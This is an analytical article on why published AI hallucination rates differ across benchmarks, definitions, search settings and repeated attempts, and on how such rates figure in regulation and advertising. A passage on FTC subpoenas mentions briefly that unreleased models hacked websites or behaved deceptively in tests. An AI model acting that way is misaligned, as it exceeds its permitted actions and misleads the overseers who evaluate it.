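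Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 60%, or 30 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If a new grader marks 7 of the wrong answers as partial, the rate falls to 46%, but the index rises by only 0.9 points. If the grader instead accepts 5 of the wrong answers as correct, the rate falls to 56% and the index rises by 0.6 points.

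One model, Command A+, allows a rough comparison. Its hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was still the original 14% later in August. But Command A+ declines most questions, and a refusal leaves a grader little to decide. Models that attempt nearly every question give a grader many more chances to change a verdict, so their rates could have shifted more.

The index figures can't isolate the new grader's effect on AA-Omniscience either. In the same update, Artificial Analysis changed the graders of two other tests and adopted a new version of a third, a banking test with revised tasks and scoring. It also didn't say whether the new grader had marked the models' stored answers or fresh ones. Models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so if the answers were fresh, some of the change in scores would come from the models. Later scores don't help,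 because when Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October, it removed the questions that had become too easy.

To measure the grader's effect, Artificial Analysis could have the old and new graders mark the same stored answers and publish how many answers moved from each grade to another. The old grader could then mark a fresh set of answers to show how much the rate varies between runs. If the rate changed by five points with the new grader but only half a point between runs, almost all of the change would be due to the grader.

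## Comparing rates and rankings across benchmarks

Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 range from about 1% to 81%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard and 88% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in the same month.

| Test | Settings | What the percentage counts | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 2025 | No search | False claims in long answers | About 1% | – |
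| ChatGPT conversations, August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking, with search | Claims with a factual error | 4.5% | – |
| Vectara, November 2025 | The model reads the article | Summaries that HHEM scored below 0.5 | Over 10% | 13.6% |
| FACTS closed-book questions, December 2025 | No search | Questions without a correct answer | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| HalluHard, February 2026 | GPT-5 Thinking, no search | Unsupported claims, and programming answers with invented code | 64.8% | 61.9% |
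| AA-Omniscience v1, November 2025 | GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, no search | Wrong answers per missed question | 81% | 88% |

The LongFact figure, which Fan and colleagues cite, is roughly the lowest rate in the GPT-5 family. The FACTS figures come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. FACTS, a suite of four tests from Google, reports accuracy, so the table subtracts its scores from 100%. A refusal therefore counts the same as a wrong answer.

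Definitions explain part of the range. Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of its denominator. As a share of all questions, GPT-5's wrong answers come to about 49% instead of 81%. But the questions differ too. LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, while GPT-5 answered only 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. To separate these effects, we need comparisons that keep the definition fixed and change something else.

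### New questions under the same definition

In August 2025, Vectara's leaderboard listed ten leading models with hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.3%. It used about 1,000 articles, so a rate of 0.8% meant about 8 summaries with hallucinations and a rate of 1.2% meant about 12. With differences this small, chance could easily have decided the order.

In November, Vectara switched to 3,792 simple articles and 3,939 complex ones, many of them longer than before. It gives a journalist's account of panic attacks as an example of a simple article, and a page from a technical manual about which pins a chip reads when it starts up as an example of a complex one.

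The lowest rate on the new articles was 3.3%. Any of August's ten leaders that Vectara retested and listed must therefore have had a rate at least two and a half times as high as before, even though Vectara's definition of a hallucination hadn't changed. Vectara also reworded the prompt, which may explain part of the increase. But its breakdown suggests that the articles matter a lot, since rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally higher for longer ones.

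The mix of articles can therefore change a model's rate. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries of simple articles and 12% of its summaries of complex ones. On Vectara's nearly even mix, its rate would be 8.6%. If four-fifths of the articles were simple, it would be 6.4%.

Rates rise even more when the judge and the tasks change along with the articles. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from FaithJudge, Vectara's other judge. Three of August's ten leaders also appear on the poster.

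| Model | Vectara's leaderboard, August 2025 | FaithJudge leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini at high reasoning effort | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |

Both leaderboards measure faithfulness to a source, but o3-mini goes from the lowest rate of the three to the highest. The Gemini versions may differ, since Vectara tested an experimental release from March.

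For AA-Omniscience v1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis by contrast removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to show differences between models. It notes that most models' net scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't become worse.

A model's published hallucination rate can stay the same when testers remove questions from a benchmark. This can happen if, for example, the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 200, and the testers then remove 300 of the questions it answered correctly.

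| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 700 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Wrong per question | 20% | 29% |
| Wrong per attempt | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong per missed question | 50% | 50% |

Removing questions that a model answered correctly doesn't change its hallucination rate under Artificial Analysis' definition, because the denominator excludes correct answers. This is an advantage, since adding or removing easy questions changes the other rates. But if a weaker model had got some of the removed questions wrong, its rate would change.

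Error rates also depend on the source of the questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six commercial chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, researchers produced 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting in each of six regional BBC services. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but 79.3% for the Hindi one. The 20.7% error rate on the Hindi service's questions was nearly twice the next-highest rate, even though the chatbots, dates, format and definition of an error were the same for all six services.

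Fan and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate experiment with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline the questions about invented works and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works leave some trace in the training data, which makes a model more likely to guess. A test built from made-up names, like the third one in HalluLens, may therefore give a much lower hallucination rate than one built from little-known facts.

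Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also affect the measured rate. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA contain errors. GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, so more than half of the remaining 4.9% could reflect mistakes in the test. Google researchers later released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with corrected answers and fewer duplicates. The same model could have a lower error rate on that version than on the original.

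### Search and reasoning settings

HalluHard isolates the effect of web search fairly well, because it uses the same opening questions, judge and definition with and without search. Search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

Search didn't reliably help with every subject. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. On the programming questions, Opus's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search. Both increases are small enough to be chance.

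Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources explains some of the difference between the two models. Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved, so GPT-5.2 may have described papers it couldn't read.

The effect of search also depends on the questions. With search, GPT-5 Thinking's accuracy on SimpleQA is close to the maximum that the answer key allows. SimpleQA asks for short facts, which are usually visible in a search result, whereas a HalluHard answer has to summarize a source correctly.

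Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. The table shows Fan and colleagues' results on the legal questions without search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | – |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 looks about as reliable as Opus when it answers without reasoning, and much more reliable when it reasons at high effort. Opus's rate hardly changes with reasoning. GPT-5.2's rate doesn't fall steadily as effort increases, since it was higher at medium effort than at low. Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to make things up. They also varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and found it made little difference.

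On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three reasoning effort levels, with accuracy of 77%, 78% and 79%. A comparison that omits the effort level might be harmless for a model like this one but seriously misleading for another.

### Asking the same question more than once

Most tests score one answer to each question or average over attempts. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on November 24, 2026, repeats the same easy questions, including grade-school arithmetic, basic reading comprehension and simple logic puzzles. A model gets credit only if it is right every time.

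Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If a model needed to be right only once across its attempts, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The lowest failure rate is therefore 7.6% under the stricter rule behind the first scores, while twelve models have failure rates of 0.7% or less under the lenient rule. The lenient rule also barely distinguishes between the leading models.

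Even when errors are rare, a model's measured error rate can depend heavily on how the tester scores repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. If it answers ten times, its expected error rate is 1% if the tester scores each answer separately. The rate rises to 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10) if all ten answers must be correct, and falls to practically zero if only one must be.

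In practice, errors aren't independent. A model may be completely reliable on most questions and unreliable on a few, which would make the strict failure rate lower than this calculation implies. The exam also counts all wrong answers, including arithmetic mistakes, so it isn't a hallucination test in the narrower sense.

Rewording a question can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) introduces a measure of how consistent a model's results are across prompts, and reports over 50% inconsistency on some tests, including the medical test Med-HALT.

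This doesn't mean that a model's hallucination rate on Med-HALT could be off by 50 percentage points, because the overall rate can stay the same even if the answer to an individual question is unpredictable. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong with one wording and 20 wrong with another, but only 5 questions are in both groups. Its rate is 20% both times, even though it gets 35 different questions wrong at least once.

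Ganesh and colleagues also found that hallucination detectors measure consistency rather than correctness, so they could miss an error that a model always repeats. Retrieving documents helped overall but could introduce new inconsistencies. A test of a model with search should therefore repeat its questions, particularly since the search results may also change.

The date on which a chatbot is tested also matters. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The chatbots answered many of these questions accurately, but sometimes presented outdated information as current or did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. One model failed to give a coherent answer.

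In response to some of Full Fact's questions, several chatbots described rules that applied in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A tester in England who didn't specify a location might mark such an answer correct, while one in Scotland might not.

### Measuring whether two tests agree on a ranking

Rates from different tests may be hard to compare, but the tests could still rank models similarly. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

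To calculate it, rank the models from best to worst on each test. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, and there are no ties, then:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The four parts of FACTS provide a small example. The grounding part tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. The closed-book part asks for facts without search, the search part lets models use the web, and the multimodal part tests descriptions of images. Hacks/Hackers gives these accuracy scores:

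| Part | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Closed-book | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Search | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Multimodal | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

On grounding, GPT-5 ranks first and Gemini second. On the closed-book questions, Gemini ranks first and GPT-5 second. Opus is third on both. The squared differences in rank are 1, 1 and 0, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8), or 0.5. The other three parts rank the models identically, so the correlation between any two of them is 1.

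Neither figure means much with only three models. If the rankings were random, the correlation would be 0.5 or higher half the time. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps. Opus trails the leader by 7.5 points on grounding but by 45.8 points on closed-book questions.

Opus ranks last of these three models on every part of FACTS but has the lowest average hallucination rate of the three on HalluHard without search. Refusals may be part of the reason, because declining a question lowers accuracy on FACTS, whereas HalluHard's claim-based tests count only the claims a model makes.

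### Correlations between leaderboards

The website Suprmind collects published hallucination rates and lists 19 models with figures from both AA-Omniscience v1 and Vectara. The correlation between the two sets of rates is about −0.05, so a model's position on one leaderboard is almost no help in predicting its position on the other.

Nineteen models are too few to establish that factuality and faithfulness are unrelated. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.50 to 0.43, so the relationship could be anything from moderately negative to moderately positive. The figures are also second-hand, and a collection like this can easily pair a model's score on one benchmark with its score on another at a different reasoning setting.

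Even a precise correlation couldn't isolate the effect of the definition. AA-Omniscience tests models on short questions without documents, while Vectara tests them on summarizing articles. The benchmarks also use different judges and denominators, and may have tested different versions of the same model. Each of these differences could lower the correlation, as could random error, which matters most when the models' true rates are close together.

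A University of Hong Kong study holds more of these factors constant, because one laboratory tested the same 37 models for both factual and faithful hallucinations. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* defines "factual" hallucinations as output that conflicts with the real world, and "faithful" hallucinations as output that conflicts with the user's instructions or the supplied context. The researchers tested for factual hallucinations by asking models to retrieve information, identify false statements, and respond to questions with contradictory premises. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, describes the setting as Chinese-language, so the results may not carry over to English.

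Each model received a score out of 100 for avoiding each type, with higher scores being better. Six of the models illustrate how the two scores can differ:

| Model | Factual | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 80 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 64 | 96 |
| o3 | 49 | 100 |
| Grok 3 | 36 | 84 |

Across all 37 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.59, with a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.77. Models that were better at avoiding one type of hallucination tended to be better at avoiding the other, with some large exceptions. OpenAI's o3 had a perfect faithfulness score but was in a five-way tie for 14th on factuality. Claude 4 Opus scored nine points higher on factuality and four points lower on faithfulness with reasoning turned on.

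All 37 models scored higher on faithfulness than on factuality, with averages of 78 and 46. HKU Business School concludes that models tend to follow instructions strictly but make up facts. This is one possible explanation, but the faithfulness tasks may simply have been easier. We can't infer from these scores which ability is stronger unless the two sets of tasks are equally hard.

There are two other reasons for caution. The study's "faithful hallucinations" include formatting errors and failures to meet key requirements of the instructions, which most definitions of faithfulness leave out. The faithfulness scores are all multiples of four, which suggests a fairly small number of test items. Nine models tied at 80, and a finer scale might have separated them.

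Seven of the Hong Kong models also appear on the FaithJudge poster: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, Grok 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. If faithfulness is a distinct ability that both tests measure, FaithJudge's ranking of these models should resemble the Hong Kong faithfulness ranking more than the Hong Kong factuality ranking.

| Pair of tests | Models | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
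|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1 and Vectara | 19 | −0.05 | −0.50 to 0.43 |
| Hong Kong factual and Hong Kong faithful | 37 | 0.59 | 0.32 to 0.77 |
| FaithJudge and Hong Kong faithful | 7 | 0.60 | −0.31 to 0.94 |
| FaithJudge and Hong Kong factual | 7 | 0.36 | −0.56 to 0.88 |

The results point in the expected direction, but they are very weak evidence because the intervals overlap almost completely. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent when many are versions of one another. The Hong Kong researchers may also have used a different version of DeepSeek-R1.

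The range of models affects these correlations too. The Hong Kong study includes both leading models and much weaker ones, which almost any sensible test will separate. A comparison limited to the best models will usually give a lower correlation, because small differences between tests are then enough to change the order. The correlations of 0.59 and −0.05 therefore don't show that the Hong Kong study's two definitions are closer to each other than Artificial Analysis' and Vectara's are.

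### Scoring the same answers under two definitions

The only way to isolate the effect of the definition is to score the same outputs under two definitions. Fan and colleagues' results allow this for HalluHard's research questions because their judge recorded separately whether each claim's source existed as cited and whether that source supported the claim.

| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source doesn't support the claim |
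|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

If only invented or wrongly cited sources count as hallucinations, the two models with search have similar rates, 6.4% and 7.0%. If unsupported content counts, GPT-5.2's rate is 22 points higher than Opus's. A law firm worried about fake citations would have little reason to prefer either model on this evidence, while a firm that relies on the models' descriptions of sources should prefer Opus.

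For GPT-5.2, the definition of hallucination affects the measured rate more than search does. Turning search on lowers the share of claims with unsupported content from 73.8% to 51.6%. Counting only bad references in the same search-enabled answers lowers the rate further, to 6.4%.

A change of definition can also change rates a lot without changing the ranking much. In FaithBench, counting benign and questionable additions as hallucinations raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 48% to 83%. But for the six FaithBench models tabulated earlier, the correlation between the rankings under the strictest and most lenient definitions is 0.84. Most of the difference between the two rankings comes from Sonnet's drop in rank.

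Changing the rules for counting hallucinations affects the ranking more when models differ in the behavior the rules cover, such as adding harmless background or declining questions. If all models did these things at similar rates, the change would raise or lower every model's hallucination rate but leave the order mostly intact.

No single percentage can describe how much of the difference between published rates comes from definitions. On HalluHard's research questions, the definition can change a rate by 45 points. On Vectara's leaderboard, the rates of leading models more than doubled when the articles and prompt changed but the definition stayed the same. An experiment to separate the effect of the definition from that of the test material would give several models two sets of questions, score every answer under each definition, and repeat the process to measure random variation.

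### Rankings that stay stable

Some rankings barely change when the questions change. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two sets and found a correlation of r = 0.991. This appears to be a correlation between scores, not ranks, but it also means that the two sets put the models in nearly the same order.

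On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. We would expect the opposite if developers had trained their models on the public questions, so this is reassuring. The correlation between public and private scores is high partly because the 86 models differ widely in ability. It also applies only to questions of the same kind, with the same grader and scoring rule, so it doesn't show that AA-Omniscience would agree with another test.

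HalluHard shows some stability across subjects as well. The following rank correlations use Fan and colleagues' results for all 15 model configurations without search.

| Subjects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Research and medicine | 0.96 |
| Law and research | 0.95 |
| Law and medicine | 0.88 |
| Law and programming | 0.86 |
| Research and programming | 0.79 |
| Medicine and programming | 0.72 |

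Models rank similarly in law, research and medicine, even though their hallucination rates differ greatly between these subjects. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 33.5% of its legal claims and 75.3% of its research claims, but ranked first in both. All three subjects use the same definition of hallucination.

The correlations with programming are lower. The programming questions use their own definition of hallucination and count hallucinations by answer instead of by claim. DeepSeek-Reasoner moves the most, from seventh in medicine to last in programming. The different definition may explain the lower correlations, but programming is also a different skill, and with 15 models, the gap between correlations of 0.72 and 0.88 could be due to chance.

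Newer and larger models from the same company also tended to do better on HalluHard. Average hallucination rates fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 Nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 Mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. The Claude ranking holds in all four subjects. The GPT-5 ranking holds in all but medicine, where GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 are nearly tied (92.7% and 92.8%). Such consistent rankings are more trustworthy than a difference of one or two points between rival companies' best models.

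## Using hallucination rates in law, procurement and public claims

Consumer protection law applies to an advertised hallucination rate as it does to any other selling point. Regulators can act if the rate is misleading, but they can't easily tell whether it is unless the company explains how it calculated the rate.

### The Texas case against Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for staff. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries, covering over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It credited a mix of AI methods and human supervision, and said it guaranteed the low rate in its contracts.

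Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces' advertising and announced a settlement in September 2024. According to his office's press release, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time, and the company had advertised a severe hallucination rate of "<1 per 100,000". Paxton's office concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

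The settlement requires Pieces to explain what any metric in its marketing means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also tell hospitals about the software's known limitations and the ways its output could harm patients. The settlement doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate or prescribe a definition of hallucination. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

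Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that Paxton's announcement brought up patient safety when the agreement dealt only with how the company reported hallucination rates under its own severity system. It also said there was no industry-wide system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. The agreement runs for five years, but the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025, according to Mergr's *Smarter Technologies Acquires Pieces*.

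Neither side's announcement gives the number of summaries checked or the number of errors found, so the case doesn't show how often the software hallucinated.

The size of the claim is also unclear. The 2023 announcement gives the rate as "<.001" in its opening points and, equivalently, as less than 0.1% in its text. The rate Texas objected to was 1 per 100,000, or 0.001%, which is a hundred times lower. In a million summaries, the first rate would mean up to 1,000 severe hallucinations and the second 10. Pieces may have improved its software between the two claims, or someone may have miswritten .001 as .001%.

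### How much checking a very low rate requires

Suppose reviewers check n summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, they need to check enough summaries to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Claimed maximum rate | Summaries to check without finding a severe hallucination |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
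| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Reviewing the summaries in the last row at two minutes each would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. This assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. Pieces had generated enough summaries for such a check, but a company making this claim should be able to show that it did one.

A hospital couldn't test the claim in an ordinary trial, because it would probably find no severe hallucinations whether the true rate was 0.1% or 0.001%. If it reviewed 300 summaries, the chance of finding none would be 74% at the higher rate and 99.7% at the lower.

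The advertised rate might still be right under a narrow enough definition. Asgari and colleagues found 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes written by GPT-4, which is 19,000 times as many as 1 per 100,000, but they counted errors before anyone had corrected the notes. If Pieces set a high bar for "severe" and counted only errors that remained after its human reviewers corrected the notes, the same software would have a much lower rate. A hospital would need to know this, because the rate would then depend on the reviewers' work as well as the model's.

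Pieces also compared its rate with the results of studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. This comparison favors the software, because a medical record can build up over many years and a hospital summary covers much less. Those studies also didn't use Pieces' definition of a severe error.

Pieces was right that there is no common severity scale. Abridge, which also sells software for writing clinical notes, uses its own categories for how well the conversation supports a claim and how serious an unsupported claim is (*Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes*). Two vendors can therefore mean different things when they advertise a "severe" hallucination rate. Bednarczyk et al. (2026) wrote in May that structured methods for assessing the safety risks of AI-written clinical summaries were still limited.

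### Later enforcement

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado over another accuracy claim. The company had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found an accuracy of only 53% on general content, and that Workado had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing. A hallucination rate measured on simple documents could similarly mislead buyers who plan to use the product on complex ones.

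In October 2026, the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

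These demands gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they don't establish that either company did anything wrong. The FTC hasn't publicly linked the investigation to hallucination rates. The incidents behind it involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Marketing materials could include claims about accuracy, but it's too early to call this a hallucination case.

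Courts have also dealt with individual hallucinations, where the rate matters much less. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes a May 2026 ruling by the Regional Court of Munich that Google was directly liable for harmful falsehoods in its AI-written search summaries because they were Google's "own statement". A person whom a summary falsely accuses of fraud suffers the same harm whether the product's hallucination rate is 10% or 0.1%.

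Voss also cites a tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. The increase is strong evidence of a growing problem for courts, but it isn't a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The number of cases could rise eightfold even as the tools improved, if more lawyers used them or more judges checked citations.

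### What official rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their providers must declare the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention hallucination or prescribe a metric, although it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

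The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules until December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 for the second.

In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, AI 600-1, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation" to "hallucination" and defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers outputs that depart from the prompt or contradict the model's earlier statements, so it combines three standards, factuality, faithfulness and consistency. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't explain how to calculate a rate from the definition.

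In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England asks health organizations to assess a product's clinical safety before using it, and clinicians to check the notes it produces. The guidance doesn't give a formula for a hallucination rate or set a maximum rate.

| Text | Definition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None for hallucination | None, only an "appropriate" level of accuracy |
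| NIST AI 600-1 | Defines confabulation, but not its unit or denominator | None |
| NHS England guidance on AI scribes | None that would fix a rate | None |
| Texas settlement | Pieces must supply and explain its own | None |

The wording of a definition can determine whether an omission counts as a hallucination. Suppose a discharge summary accurately lists a patient's medicines but leaves out a penicillin allergy. It contains no false statement, so it probably isn't a confabulation in NIST's sense. But *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content, which could include this summary. According to *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024), the Texas settlement describes a hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which could also include it.

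### What a buyer can do with a rate

Singer and colleagues, who are lawyers, suggest that companies buying AI tools turn the terms of the Texas settlement into questions for vendors. A hospital could ask what counts as a severe hallucination, who decides, how many outputs the vendor checked, and whether anyone corrected them before the check. A vendor who can't answer these questions probably doesn't have a meaningful hallucination rate.

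If a hospital's contract promises a severe-hallucination rate below 0.1% but lets the vendor decide what is severe, the hospital may never be able to show a breach. A better contract would name an outside reviewer, describe the sample, and state what the vendor owes if the product fails.

A vendor's rate is most useful for deciding which products to try. The hospital should then run the leading candidates on the same sample of its own consultations, with the same reviewers. This removes most of the differences in definition and test material, and shows how the products handle the hospital's specialties and accents.

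The hospital also needs to know which errors its staff would catch. Bednarczyk and colleagues adapt an engineering method that rates each kind of failure by how often it occurs, how serious it is, and how hard it is to detect. Engineers often multiply the three ratings into one score. On scales from 1 to 5, a plausible but wrong drug dose might rate 2 for frequency, 5 for severity and 4 for difficulty of detection, giving a score of 40. A misspelled street name might rate 5, 1 and 1, giving a score of 5. The wrong dose is the better reason to reject a product, even though the misspelling would contribute more to a hallucination rate.

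Sometimes a buyer only has to show that a particular document is defective, which doesn't require a hallucination rate. Voss recounts how Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government for a review priced at about A$440,000 because the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

### The claim that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of questions

Voss reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". The figure comes from AA-Omniscience v1.1, which excludes correctly answered questions from its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 48.9% of the questions correctly, so the 4.2% is a share of the other 51.1%.

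Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 489 correctly and about 21 wrongly. It would decline the other 490 or get them partly right. It would therefore be wrong on about 2% of all questions, half the rate Voss's wording implies.

By coincidence, 4.2% is also about the share of the model's attempts that were wrong, leaving aside partial answers. The model answered almost exactly half the questions correctly, so the number it attempted (510) is nearly the same as the number it did not answer correctly (511). The sentence "4.2% of its answers were wrong" would therefore have been accurate.

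The same mistake would be much more serious with other models. Claude Fable 5.2 had a hallucination rate of 57% on this test but gave wrong answers to only about 12% of all questions. A journalist who used Voss's wording would report that the model hallucinates on 57% of factual questions, nearly five times the true figure. Voss may also have made this mistake with Grok 4.2, which the article says hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions, based on data from an earlier version of the test.

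The article compares these figures with rates from Vectara's leaderboard, which it calls "the easy cases". But Vectara's leaderboard measures faithfulness and AA-Omniscience measures factual recall, so Gemini 4 Carbon's lower rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't mean that recalling obscure facts is easier than summarizing.

The 4.2% rate, which Voss also calls a "meaningful error floor" for any product built on the model, comes from a test that has difficult questions and doesn't allow web search. A product that looks things up or handles simpler questions could make fewer errors, so the rate isn't a floor. A product that writes long reports could make more errors.

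A headline in Tom's Hardware is better supported. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate" and attributed the claim to benchmarks. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon has a far lower hallucination rate than most leading models, whichever denominator is used. The claim would be clearer if it named the test. An accurate short version might be: "On a test of factual recall without web search, Gemini 4 Carbon got 49% of questions right and about 2% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest."

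### The claim that hallucinations were getting worse

In May 2025, *The New York Times* published "A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse", by Cade Metz and Karen Weise. Much of its evidence came from PersonQA, an OpenAI test that asks models about public figures. OpenAI's newest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had higher hallucination rates on this test than the older o1. The claim that hallucination rates are rising in reasoning models soon appeared in research papers, including *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025).

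OpenAI published each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. If both are shares of all questions, we can also work out how often each model gave neither a right nor a wrong answer, and how often it was wrong when it did answer.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

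OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The figures support this, since o3 attempted 29 more questions in every hundred than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. But a larger share of o3's attempts were also wrong, so its willingness to answer doesn't fully explain the increase in errors, and it was less reliable than o1 on this test.

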